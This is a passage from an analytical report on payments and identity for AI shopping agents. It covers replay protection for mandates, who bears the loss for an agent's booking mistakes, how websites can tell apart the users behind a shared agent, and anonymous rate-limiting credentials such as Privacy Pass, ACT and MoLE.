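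- It computed a fingerprint of the task, agent, seller and permitted action, and compared it with one inside the mandate.
- It looked up and recorded the mandate's nonce in a single step, and rejected any repeat.

They then sent many requests at once, including mandates presented twice to the same seller and mandates redirected to another seller or task. The baseline stopped none of the attacks, and the new program stopped all of them. In one test with a sample of 5,000, the new program also rejected no legitimate requests. The nonce check alone stopped repeated mandates but not redirected ones, and the fingerprint check alone did the opposite.

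As in Prakash's tests of AIP, the perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the baseline lacked the rules that the attacks broke. The tests are more useful for showing that a system needs both checks and can run them without much delay. At 10,000 requests a second, checking a mandate took 3.72 milliseconds, including 1.21 milliseconds for the two additional checks.

Storage is also manageable, although Lan and colleagues understate it. They report a peak of about 12 megabytes and argue that the nonce record stops growing. But their storage test lasted only ten seconds, so the record held at most about 100,000 nonces, at roughly 120 bytes each. If the program kept each nonce for 60 seconds, as they suggest, it would hold 600,000 at the same rate and need about 72 megabytes, which is still very little for a payment company.

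The study predates version 0.2, which added replay protections. A closed Payment Mandate now names the payee and contains the fingerprint of one order, so redirecting the mandate to another seller should fail. The sample closed mandates that an agent signs also include a nonce.

These changes don't fully protect the absent traveller. Suppose the agent tries to buy the 280-euro seat, receives no reply, and buys a 290-euro seat from a second airline. The first purchase then turns out to have succeeded. Each closed mandate is new, with its own nonce and order, and is below 300 euros. The traveller has paid 570 euros for two seats on the same day.

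AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it receives a receipt rejecting the first, and ordinary software rather than the AI model must enforce this rule. The wallet, card network and payment processor are allowed to reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The traveller's protection therefore depends partly on software belonging to the operator whose agent made the mistake.

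### Reserving the money first

The wallet could prevent the second purchase by setting money aside before it approves the first. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, ChainIT, built this way. The system computes a fingerprint of the exact transaction and checks it against the agent's limits. It then reserves the amount and issues a credential that works once, for that transaction only. The payment system uses up the credential at the moment it commits to the payment.

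As with nonces, the check and the reservation have to be a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both find 300 euros available. The second request then finds only what the first has left:

| Event | Reserved or spent | Available |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller sets the limit | €0 | €300 |
| The agent requests €280 for the first airline | €280 | €20 |
| The agent requests €290 for the second airline and is refused | €280 | €20 |
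| The first airline confirms that the sale failed | €0 | €300 |
| The agent requests €290 again | €290 | €10 |

The fourth step has to wait for a definite answer from the airline. If the wallet released the money just because the airline was slow to reply, the traveller could still get two tickets. But if the airline never answers, the wallet keeps holding the money, and the agent may miss the chance to book the second flight.

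A spending limit doesn't ensure that the agent buys only one ticket. Two 140-euro seats would fit within a 300-euro limit, so the wallet has to count purchases as well. It also needs a record of every attempt. If the traveller lets the agent choose between cards in two different wallets, neither wallet will have a record of what the other has reserved.

Blackburn and colleagues describe their own company's product and report no experiment. But the basic idea doesn't depend on that product, and AP2 already includes part of it, since an open Payment Mandate for repeated purchases can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments.

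### The wrong Friday

None of these protections helps if the agent misunderstands the request. On Wednesday 9 December, "next Friday" can mean the 11th or the 18th. The agent might book a flight for the 11th when the traveller meant the 18th, and the traveller might not discover the mistake until after the flight has left.

TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes a similar case, in which an agent interprets "under $500 at travel merchants" differently from its user and books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the agent keeps to the spending limit and the seller processes the order correctly. Card disputes usually turn on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the agent's mistake.

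If the traveller was present, the consent screen probably showed them the date, so they could have caught the error. An absent traveller may have had less chance to catch it, because they approved a list of acceptable flights and AP2 requires only an identifier and a title for each item. A title such as "Lisbon, economy, one way" would not have shown the wrong date.

Resolving the dispute fairly would require knowing what the traveller asked for and how the agent interpreted it, but the mandates contain only the resulting limits. AP2 deliberately keeps users' conversations with their agents from sellers, which is reasonable because they may include private details, such as why the traveller was going to Lisbon. The operator may well have a record of the conversation, but it has a stake in the dispute because its agent made the mistake.

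Banks have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a payments conference in November 2026 discussed how a bank might see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the shopper had authorised. That would help if the agent had exceeded a recorded limit, but not if it had chosen the wrong Friday and the record contained only its interpretation of the shopper's request.

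### Who bears the loss

Under Visa's current rules, the traveller will probably bear the loss if the agent's operator is registered. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that rules from October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. The traveller's complaint goes through the ordinary dispute procedure, because the rules don't create a separate one for agents. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants and has an interest in making the risks sound serious, but this rule favours its customers.

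Under the ordinary procedure for purchases without a physical card, the airline, as the seller, pays unless it wins the dispute. It has a good case here, because it can show a signed mandate and a flight that left as advertised. In some purchases with network tokens and extra authentication, liability for fraud moves from the seller to the customer's bank. That probably wouldn't help the airline or the traveller, since nobody has committed fraud.

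A dispute over an agent's purchase may harm an airline even if the airline gets its money back. Chargeflow notes that such disputes still count towards the ratios that Visa and Mastercard use to monitor sellers. A seller that receives many of these disputes therefore has a reason to turn agents away.

American Express gives its cardholders more protection. It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. A traveller with one of its cards should get the 280 euros back if the company accepts that the agent made an error. Chargeflow points out that American Express didn't say in its promise how it will treat the seller.

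According to Chargeflow, no card rule makes the operator liable. An operator could accept liability in its terms of service, which would give the traveller a claim under that contract. Without such a term, the traveller would have to rely on general consumer law, and *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky". The doctrine of apparent authority could also count against the traveller, because the airline had good reason to believe that the agent was authorised to buy the ticket.

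This seems the wrong way round if the aim is to prevent mistakes, because the operator can train its agent to ask "the 11th or the 18th?", while the airline had no way of knowing that there was anything to ask. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The traveller agreed to let the agent spend up to 300 euros, but it is less clear that they agreed to pay for its misunderstandings.

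The argument for leaving the loss with the traveller is that they chose the agent, worded the request and could have checked the date. If operators refunded every mistake, users would have less reason to read the consent screen, and some who had changed their minds would claim a misunderstanding. An operator could limit this by keeping the original request and refunding only purchases that plainly conflict with it. "Next Friday" would still be a hard case, because the agent's reading was reasonable.

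Covering mistakes might not cost much. If purchases averaged $200, roughly as they do on Muse, and one in 200 went wrong with no refund from the seller, covering the losses would cost about a dollar per purchase. The real error rate could be much higher or lower, but operators are better placed than their users to measure it and insure against the losses.

The consent and liability rules in the UK's payment regulations still contain no specific provisions for agents. The UK Treasury's consultation on payments by agents closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow reports that the Treasury had published no response by 16 November.

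## Telling apart the users behind one shared agent

A seller that loses money on disputed purchases will want to stop serving the few customers responsible. It can block their accounts or devices if they visit the site themselves, but if they send an agent that thousands of other people also use, the seller may be able to recognise only the agent.

Suppose 10,000 people reach an airline's website through one operator's agent, and 3 of them use it to reserve seats they never pay for. Every request comes from the operator's machines. The airline can stop the abuse by blocking the operator, but that also shuts out the other 9,997 people. If each request carried an identifier for its user, the airline could block only those three.

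This *aggregation problem* also affects websites that only limit traffic. Suppose the airline accepts 1,000 requests a minute from the operator, but the honest users send 1,000 in total and the three abusers send 3,000. If the airline drops the excess at random, it serves one request in four, and the honest users lose 750 of theirs. A limit of ten requests a minute for each user would cut the abusers to 30 in total and hardly affect anyone else.

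### What the website no longer learns

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker, describes agents such as Muse and Dots as intermediaries between websites and their users. Becker compares them with VPNs, but a VPN passes on requests from each person's own browser, so the website still receives that browser's cookies and can measure how the person types and moves the pointer. When an agent works in a remote browser, the website measures the agent's behaviour instead.

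In a small test for *How Agents Show Up*, Loosemore (2026) sent Muse to a service that tells people when the council will collect their bins, and compared its visits with a human's. Muse's network address did not reveal that it was an agent, but its behaviour did once it began clicking and typing. When Loosemore let Muse choose how to get the information, it skipped the browser, called the service's API and identified itself when asked. The service could therefore recognise Muse, but recognising it did not identify which of its users had sent the request.

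Agents also weaken some signs of fraud. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee describes an account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. That would once have been strong evidence of a stolen password. Now the owner might be in London while their agents work from two American data centres.

Cookies could still help if the operator gives each user a separate browser that keeps its cookies between visits. The airline could then recognise a returning browser, but an abuser could ask for a fresh one. Agents that run on the user's own computer mostly avoid the aggregation problem, because their requests come from the user's connection.

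### A separate key for each customer

Part of the problem comes from platforms that rent browsers to other companies, such as Browserbase, whose customers include some of the largest AI applications. If a platform signs every request with one key, a website can't tell a careful customer from a careless one. Amazon signs this way for its AgentCore Browser but plans to give customers separate keys.

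To see how much this would help, suppose the 10,000 users come through 40 companies on one platform, with 250 users each.

| What the airline blocks | Users shut out | Honest users shut out |
|---|---|---|
| The whole platform | 10,000 | 9,997 |
| Three companies, if each has one abuser | 750 | 747 |
| One company, if it has all three abusers | 250 | 247 |
| Three individual users | 3 | 0 |

Separate keys greatly reduce the harm and give each company a reason to watch its own users. A ban has to outlast routine key changes, so the platform should also give each customer its own web address for publishing keys. A company that the airline blocks could still open a new account with the platform, so how well the ban works depends on how carefully the platform checks its customers.

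This approach doesn't suit consumer agents. Even at 100 bytes a key, a directory with one for each of Muse's 10 million users would take up a gigabyte. More importantly, a person's agent would show the same key to every website, which is why Meunier and Major advise against keys for individuals.

### An identifier made from the website's own login

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID distinguishes users without help from the agent's operator. When a user or their agent logs in to an account on the website, Cloudflare recognises the login before it reaches the website and converts the username into an identifier that reveals nothing to a casual reader. The website can then see how active each identifier is and block or limit it.

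Cloudflare had documented the identifier by June 2026. In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls that connect it with particular agents. According to AiSeek's summary of that announcement, *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), login records now show whether an agent logged in and which one. An account's page lists the agents that have used the account, so an analyst can notice an unfamiliar one. If an attacker has used an agent to get into someone's account, the website can block that account and still serve the agent's other users. The block also affects the account's real owner, but she would probably want the account frozen.

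Cloudflare computes the identifier and gives it to the website. The website already has the username, so the identifier hides little from the website's owner. It offers more protection if the website's security records leak or an outside analyst works with them. How much more depends on whether the username is encrypted, as Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes it, or hashed, as Lee mostly describes it. Encryption can be reversed by someone with the right key, while a hash has no such key but can be matched to an email address by anyone able to compute the hashes of a list of addresses. The protection therefore depends on Cloudflare keeping some part of the calculation secret, and neither description gives the formula.

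Each website gets a different identifier for the same user. If Maria uses the same email address at an airline and a pharmacy, the two companies receive unrelated strings, so they cannot match her records by comparing identifiers.

A banned user can get a new identifier by registering a new username, so the barrier is the website's sign-up page. Cloudflare offers two checks there. One flags throwaway email services, and the other rates how suspicious an address looks, partly by how random its characters are. Lee argues that having to create one credible account after another causes attackers "massive friction". That is probably true of someone who needs thousands of accounts, but the three abusers at the airline could each use a second ordinary email address. Banning them won't stop the abuse if a new account takes a euro's worth of effort and brings in five euros before the next ban. The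 checks may also count against honest people who give every shop a different random address to protect their privacy.

The identifier's main limitation is that it requires a login, so the airline can't use it for visitors who only search for fares, and a newspaper can't use it for readers without accounts. The identifier is also an optional feature in early access, available only to large customers that buy Cloudflare's bot management service.

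### Restoring what the website had before

Becker wants to solve the wider problem with open standards that let an agent show a website who operates it and whom it is acting for. The proposal is based on the paper's *Intermediation Principle*, which Rijo (2026) quotes in full in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*: the business relationship between users and websites, and everyone's responsibilities for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". In practice, a website should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who sends an agent, just as if the user had come in person. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because agents can work around the clock and do many things at once.

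The principle is reasonable, but it limits websites as well as helping them. Someone who visits a news site directly can read an article without giving a name and delete the cookies afterwards. An agent that attached a permanent identifier to every request would give the site more information about its user than a direct visit does. The principle therefore supports identifying users for a booking or a login much more than for reading a page.

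The paper lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, including disputed purchases, misuse of passwords, and articles that agents read without anyone seeing the advertisements. Perhaps the most telling concerns blocking, which websites used against older intermediaries. A website could refuse VPN traffic and ask visitors to switch the VPN off, but Becker argues that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, but nobody has shown that they make up most traffic overall. Refusing all agents would become expensive for a shop much earlier, for example if a tenth of its customers came through them.

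Becker also argues that websites bear the harm from nearly all 14 problems. This is doubtful for disputed purchases, since Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for a registered agent's actions. When a website blocks a whole operator, it also harms the operator's honest users.

Cloudflare sells the controls that the paper recommends using until standards exist. The airline example shows that the aggregation problem is real, but Cloudflare's commercial interest is a reason to consider remedies it doesn't sell. The airline could report the abusive requests to the operator, which already knows which users sent them and can ban those users. The airline would then need no identifier. This would work well with a conscientious operator, but the airline couldn't verify that the operator had acted against a paying customer. An operator's ban would also be harsher than the airline's, because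 someone the airline wrongly accused would lose the agent on every website.

Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition that will develop the standards and take its work to the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the members. It matters a great deal whether Meta and OpenAI are among them, because before a user logs in, usually only the agent's operator can tell the website that two requests came from the same person.

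### Asking for proof about the person

Becker grades user identity on a four-level scale. The tools that exist so far can reveal anything from the name of a platform to the name of a person, and they differ in whether a banned user can return:

| What the website learns | Tool | Can a banned user return? |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator or platform sent the agent | Ordinary signed request | The website can't ban one user |
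| Which company on the platform uses the agent | Separate signing keys | The website can't ban one user |
| Which account the agent is using | Hashed User ID | Yes, with a new account |
| That the user is a particular unique person, unnamed | World's AgentKit | Only with another person's credential |
| One fact about the user, such as age | x401 | The fact may not single anyone out |
| The user's verified name | x401 | Only with false or borrowed identity documents |

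AgentKit comes from World, which issues digital credentials to people after scanning their irises to check that they haven't registered before. Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents* describes an early version that lets developers link many agents to one verified person. A website could then offer one free trial to each person, however many agents or accounts they have. Hashed User ID can't enforce that limit, but AgentKit requires a far more intrusive check of its users.

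The x401 protocol appears twice in the table because the website chooses what to ask for. Proof, a company that verifies identities, released the first version on 25 June 2026, according to Forkast. Proof's *Introducing x401* models it on x402, a protocol for charging agents, in which the website replies to a request by stating what it needs before it will continue. With x401, it needs evidence about the user:

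1. The agent asks for a page or tries to carry out an action.
2. The website replies with a signed description of the proof it requires.
3. The agent passes this to the user's digital wallet, the software that holds the user's credentials.
4. The wallet supplies a suitable credential, and the agent presents it to the website.
5. The website checks who issued the credential, what it proves and whether it covers this action, and then lets the agent continue.

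Proof's *x401* specification leaves the credential's format to other standards and is not meant to authenticate every agent. The proof can show the user's country of residence, membership of a professional body, or authority to sign for a company, or simply that the user is a person.

Proof that a user is over 18 is the same for every adult, so it wouldn't help the airline pick out the three abusers among its 10,000 visitors. A verified name would help, but the airline would also have to collect the names of 9,997 people who had done nothing wrong.

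AP2 lets a bank issue the user a credential for signing mandates, and Visa's scheme can link an agent to a customer. Forkast therefore goes too far when it argues that the main payment schemes for agents, including these two, don't address who is behind the agent. x401 is more general because a website can request proof before any purchase, but it is at an early stage. In *The Identity Infrastructure for the Internet*, Proof, which like Cloudflare sells a solution to the problem it describes, presents its own digital ID as the first working credential for x401. Proof checks that ID to the middle of the US government's three levels of identity assurance.

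### Authority without a name

In the December 2026 essay on identifying agents, Flanagan asks why anyone needs to identify an agent. A court deciding who should pay for a mistake needs to know who gave the agent its instructions, but a server operator trying to avoid overload may only need to know which requests come from the same source. If website operators collect enough information for a court whenever they need to manage load, they will learn far more than they should.

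An agent can often prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it. For example, a cinema needs evidence that an agent may collect two seats that someone has paid for. A token tied to the agent's key could provide that evidence without including the user's name.

Names and identifiers matter more with agents than with ordinary browsing because agents can disclose what their users want and their limits. Someone who looks at ten flats online reveals an interest in moving. If their agent tells each landlord the highest rent they can pay and the date they must leave their current home, it reveals how desperate they are. Flanagan also mentions people who use agents because of a disability or to work out whether they can afford to retire. Flanagan is most concerned that websites will connect such details from different parts of a person's life.

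Giving each user a different identifier on each website is meant to prevent this. For users who haven't logged in to the website, an operator could create the identifier by hashing a secret together with the user's account number and the website's name. The airline would always receive the same string for Maria, so it could block her. A hotel would receive a different string, and without the operator's secret, neither could tell that both strings were hers.

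This stops two companies from matching their lists of identifiers, but they can match other data. If Maria books with both, each probably has her name, email address and card details. Even if she only searches, the times of her visits may identify her. Suppose each of the 10,000 users sends the agent to both websites once a day, at a random time, and the two visits fall within the same minute. In a typical minute about seven other users are active, so one day's records narrow Maria's identifier at the hotel to about eight candidates. On the second day, the chance that any of the seven wrong candidates matches again is about one in 200. Real visits are less regular, but their records also include travel dates and destinations, which make matching easier.

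Separate identifiers don't limit what one website learns over time. A shop that recognises the same user for two years could infer a pregnancy or a lost job from their requests without comparing records with anyone. An agent can also reveal its user's circumstances by explaining them in a single request.

The agent's operator and Cloudflare can still link a person's activity across websites. The operator knows its users and sends their requests, and Cloudflare handles usernames for every website that turns on Hashed User ID. Lee writes that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the usernames for this service, but the people logging in have to trust the company to keep to that.

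Websites could learn less if identifiers expired. If the operator changed them every month, the shop could no longer follow someone for two years, unless a login or delivery address let it reconnect the records. But the airline's bans would expire too. An abuser blocked halfway through the month would be back in about two weeks, unless the operator carried bans over to the new identifiers. Any identifier that lets a website enforce a lasting ban also lets it recognise the user for as long, so some researchers are working on credentials that reveal no identifier.

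## Anonymous proof of good standing

Cloudflare describes the conflict between lasting bans and privacy as a trade-off among three properties, and argues that a system for controlling access can have any two of them but not all three. In a decentralised system, no single organisation decides who takes part. In an anonymous system, websites don't learn who is visiting. In an accountable system, visitors who misbehave face consequences later.

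### Testing the three-way choice

The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous. Anyone can write a browser and read a page without giving a name. But if an airline blocks an abuser, the abuser can open a new account that isn't linked to their old record.

"Log in with" buttons are decentralised and accountable. Many companies can offer one, and each website chooses which to accept. A ban applies to the user's account, so it is harder to escape. But the user has to register, and the company behind the button learns which websites they use.

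Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that makes visitors both anonymous and accountable. Its closest example is the certificate system that lets a browser confirm it has reached a bank's real server. The companies that issue certificates have to follow common rules, and public logs help expose those that don't. But a certificate names the server, so we can learn little about anonymity from this example. Private Access Tokens, which let iPhones skip puzzles, are a better example. The website doesn't learn whose phone it is, and Apple can refuse tokens to a phone that requests them suspiciously fast. Apple also decides which devices qualify, so the system isn't decentralised.

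These examples are consistent with Cloudflare's claim but don't prove it, because someone could still design a system with all three properties. Cloudflare evidently hopes this is possible. In the same article, it calls decentralisation mandatory for the open web and sets out to build something "privacy-preserving, open, accountable".

### Who does what in Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Private Access Tokens, divides the work between four parties. An attester checks something about the visitor, and an issuer signs tokens for visitors the attester has approved. The client stores the tokens and presents them to the website. The website decides which issuers to trust and how much weight to give a token.

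Cloudflare proposed in October 2025 that an agent's operator could be the attester:

| Role | An iPhone skips a puzzle | An agent searches for fares |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Apple, which checks the device and account | The agent's operator, which checks the user's login |
| Issuer | Cloudflare, for example | A company the airline trusts |
| Client | The phone | The agent |
| Website | A pizzeria | An airline |

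The operator might give each user of a shared agent up to 100 tokens an hour. If the airline required a token for every request, each hour's allowance would cover at most 100 requests, and the airline wouldn't need an identifier for any user. The operator has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer could stop trusting an operator that hands out too many tokens.

The tokens are *unlinkable*. When the airline receives one, nobody can tell from the token who obtained it or whether two tokens came from the same user, even if the airline, issuer and attester compare their records.

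Cloudflare has accepted such tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mostly for services that hide people's network addresses. The basic technique clearly works at scale, though this is little evidence of how well it would limit agents.

### Signing a message without seeing it

An issuer that could read each token while signing it could keep a list and recognise the tokens later. A *blind signature* prevents this. The client disguises the token, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the client then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original.

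In an example with small numbers, all the arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer's public key consists of the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and its private exponent is 7. The issuer signs a message by raising it to the power of 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it and seeing whether the result equals the message.

1. The client chooses the message 5 and a secret blinding factor, 2.
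2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, and sends back 28.
4. The client divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14.
5. Later, the client shows the website 5 and 14. The website computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer never saw 5 or 14. The method works because the private exponent undoes the cube. For a message *m* and a blinding factor *r*:

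(*m* × *r*³)⁷ = *m*⁷ × *r*²¹ ≡ *m*⁷ × *r* (mod 33)

The issuer's reply is therefore the real signature, *m*⁷, multiplied by *r*, and only the client knows what to divide by.

Suppose the website later shows the token to the issuer, which finds the 7 it once signed in its records. The message 2 with a blinding factor of 26 would also have produced 7, and so would any other message that shares no factor with 33, given the right blinding factor. The issuer therefore can't tell from the 7 which of these messages was blinded, no matter how much computing power it has.

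Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private exponent, so real keys use a modulus of more than 600 digits. Real systems also scramble the message with a hash before signing it. Otherwise, anyone could choose 14, cube it modulo 33 to get 5, and present 5 and 14 as a token that no issuer had signed.

In Privacy Pass, the message is a random 32-byte string called a *nullifier*. The website accepts each nullifier only once, as with a nonce.

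### What single-use tokens can't do

Suppose an agent obtains 100 tokens and uses the second to start attacking the airline's login page. The airline can block that request, but the agent still has 98 tokens. The issuer can't cancel them because it doesn't know which ones they are. It could replace its key, but this would cancel everyone else's tokens too.

The airline can't slow the agent down either. According to *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, a website can't tell whether a hundred tokens came from one client or a hundred different ones. The airline also can't tell the issuer which users caused trouble. That makes it hard for a new issuer to earn a reputation, since websites get little evidence of whether its tokens indicate good standing.

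An issuer might also want to limit requests to each website, say to 100. But if a client used the same token at an airline and a hotel, it would show both the same nullifier, and the two companies could connect the visits. The client therefore needs separate tokens for each website.

Obtaining these tokens also takes bandwidth. With the usual key size, the client sends 256 bytes and receives 256 bytes for each token, or about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. Cloudflare considers this manageable but would prefer bandwidth use to grow more slowly than the number of requests.

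### A fixed number of uses

Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a credential that a client obtains once and can use a fixed number of times. Yun and Wood work for Apple, and Faz-Hernandez works for Cloudflare. In outline, an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) contains a secret *x* that only the client knows. For its *i*th visit to a website, the client computes a tag:

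tag*ᵢ* = F(*x*, website, *i*), where 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *N*

*N* is the number of visits allowed, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *x*. The client sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the website that the client computed the tag from a properly issued secret and an allowed value of *i*, without revealing the secret.

If *N* is 3, the airline receives three tags that seem unrelated. For a fourth visit, the client has to reuse a value of *i*, which produces a tag the airline has already recorded. A hotel's website has a different name, so the same credential produces three new tags there that don't match the airline's. The client can also send several requests at once, because no tag depends on the one before.

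ARC removes the need for a separate token for every request, but the airline still can't withdraw a credential's remaining uses. Checking an ARC credential also requires the private key used to issue it, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites behind Cloudflare, unless the designers accepted the extra overhead of a version that anyone could check.

The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), the group could not develop an "attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability". ARC's tags all come from the same secret, and a large quantum computer might break the mathematics that hides this. Someone who records the tags now could then connect the visits years later. Forgery is less urgent, because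 an attacker can't forge a credential until they have such a computer. Blind signatures avoid the privacy problem, because the issuer's records are consistent with every message it could have signed.

### Credit that a website can withhold

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a website respond to what a visitor does. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, specify a token that contains a balance of *c* credits. To make a request, the client spends *s* credits and proves that its balance is large enough without revealing it. The website can then return *t* credits, where *t* is between 0 and *s*. It issues a new token with this balance:

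*c*′ = *c* − *s* + *t*

The new token has a fresh nullifier, so the website can't connect it with the old one. Suppose an airline gives an agent 100 credits, charges 10 for each request and returns 9 if nothing seems wrong:

| Request | Spent | Returned | New balance, hidden from the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a fare | 10 | 9 | 99 |
| Search for another fare | 10 | 9 | 98 |
| Try a stolen password | 10 | 0 | 88 |

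At these rates, a well-behaved agent can make 91 requests before its balance falls below 10, while an agent that never gets credits back can make only 10. The airline can also end the agent's access at once by not issuing a new token. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) presents this as a way to revoke a credential without waiting for it to expire.

Each request needs the token from the previous request, so an agent can't use one token for two requests at the same time. This limits the damage if someone shares a token with a hundred programs, but it also slows an honest agent comparing several fares at once.

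Harm that appears later is harder to deal with. The three abusers reserve seats and never pay, which the airline discovers only when the reservations lapse. It could charge 40 credits for each reservation and issue a separate token worth 40 when the traveller pays. An abuser who starts with 100 credits could leave two seats unpaid before having too few credits for another, so the three together could block six seats, and the airline would still not know who they were.

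This control takes more bandwidth. In Schlesinger and Katz's message format, a request to spend credits contains 32 × (15 + 4*L*) bytes before encoding, where *L* is the number of binary digits in the largest permitted balance. For balances up to 1,023, *L* is 10 and the request takes 1,760 bytes. The reply adds 160 bytes. A thousand requests and their replies would use about 1.9 megabytes. Obtaining a thousand blind-signed tokens would use 0.5 megabytes, and presenting them would use about 0.3 more. ACT therefore suits websites that need to adjust a visitor's access better than those that mainly want to save bandwidth.

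In his November 2025 slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents. Chrome and Firefox developers were looking at similar technology for the web.

### From personhood to good standing

A credit token scheme still needs a rule for who receives the first 100 credits. If anyone can ask for them, an abuser can discard a spent token and start again.

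In August 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed *personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder could use it to create a different pseudonym at each service, and services couldn't link the pseudonyms. They could also use it to show that they stood behind an AI agent. The credentials would limit how many accounts one person could open, but they wouldn't stop a real person from reserving seats and never paying.

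Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) also focused on people at first. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla had submitted the idea to the anti-fraud group of the W3C, which develops web standards, by 8 December 2025 (W3C, 2025). On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop PACT with the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. Websites that know their visitors well would issue anonymous tokens, which the visitors' browsers would present to other sites. A shop where Maria has been a customer for years could help her avoid a puzzle on the website of an airline she has never used.

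The announcement is unclear about what a token would prove. It describes a protocol for humans and bots to show that their traffic isn't malicious, but also says tokens would "prove that a human is in the loop". CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) noted that nobody had defined how well a website must know a visitor's "personhood", a term that now seemed to cover software acting for a person.

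The technical design that followed two weeks later depends much less on personhood. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, separate the party that vouches for a visitor, the *anchor*, from the party that controls access to a website, the *moderator*. The moderator could be the website itself or a filtering company. For Maria, the process would go like this:

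1. She logs in to the shop. The shop, acting as an anchor, gives her browser an *endorsement*.
2. She visits the airline. Its moderator asks for a credential and lists the anchors it accepts.
3. Her browser proves that it has an unused endorsement from one of those anchors, without revealing which.
4. The moderator records the endorsement's nullifier, so that nobody can use it there again, and issues a credential with some initial credit.
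5. On later visits, her browser presents the credential. The moderator learns only whether it passes the current test, and returns an updated one.

The credential can be an ACT token. A moderator issues and checks its own credentials, so it doesn't have to share a private key with anyone else. An anchor's evidence can be as strong as a paid account or as weak as a solved CAPTCHA, because the moderator can reduce a visitor's access after seeing how they behave.

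Schlesinger and colleagues give a formula for the abuse that remains possible. If an abuser can make *X* requests before losing a credential and has *E* endorsements, they can make *X* × *E* requests in total. For example, an abuser with four endorsements and 50 requests per credential can make 200 requests. A moderator that accepts more anchors will reach more honest visitors but also give some abusers more endorsements.

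Cryptography alone does not guarantee Maria's anonymity. If her browser fetched an endorsement from the shop at the moment the airline asked for one, the two companies could compare the times and probably identify her. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore discourage fetching endorsements on demand. Cookies and network addresses can also identify her.

Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not live at the end of July. The IETF has set up a mailing list for discussing MoLE, but according to the announcement, the list is not a working group. In a companion draft, *MoLE Protocols*, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) call their protocols "not final". Their plan for measuring how much abuse comes through each anchor is still a note to themselves. The July drafts expire on 7 January 2027.

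### What a credential would tell a website about an agent

Suppose Maria asks an agent in her browser to look for flights, and the agent presents her MoLE credential. The airline learns very little about the agent:

| What the airline wants to know | What the credential shows |
|---|---|
| Does anyone it trusts vouch for this visitor? | Yes, but not who |
| Is the visitor in good standing? | Yes, according to the moderator's rules |
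| Is Maria or her agent making the request? | Nothing |
| Which operator runs the agent? | Nothing |
| Has Maria agreed to what the agent is doing? | Nothing |

If the agent sends too many requests, the moderator can reduce the credit on Maria's credential, which leaves her with less access when she visits the site herself. This gives her a reason to choose a careful agent, but it is harsh if the operator's software caused the problem. An OAuth token that names both Maria and the agent would let the airline block the agent and keep serving her.

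Schlesinger and colleagues also allow for separate anchors that vouch only for agents. Websites could then set different limits for agents and people, and a faulty agent wouldn't damage its user's own standing. The disadvantage for agents is that a website could easily refuse them all.

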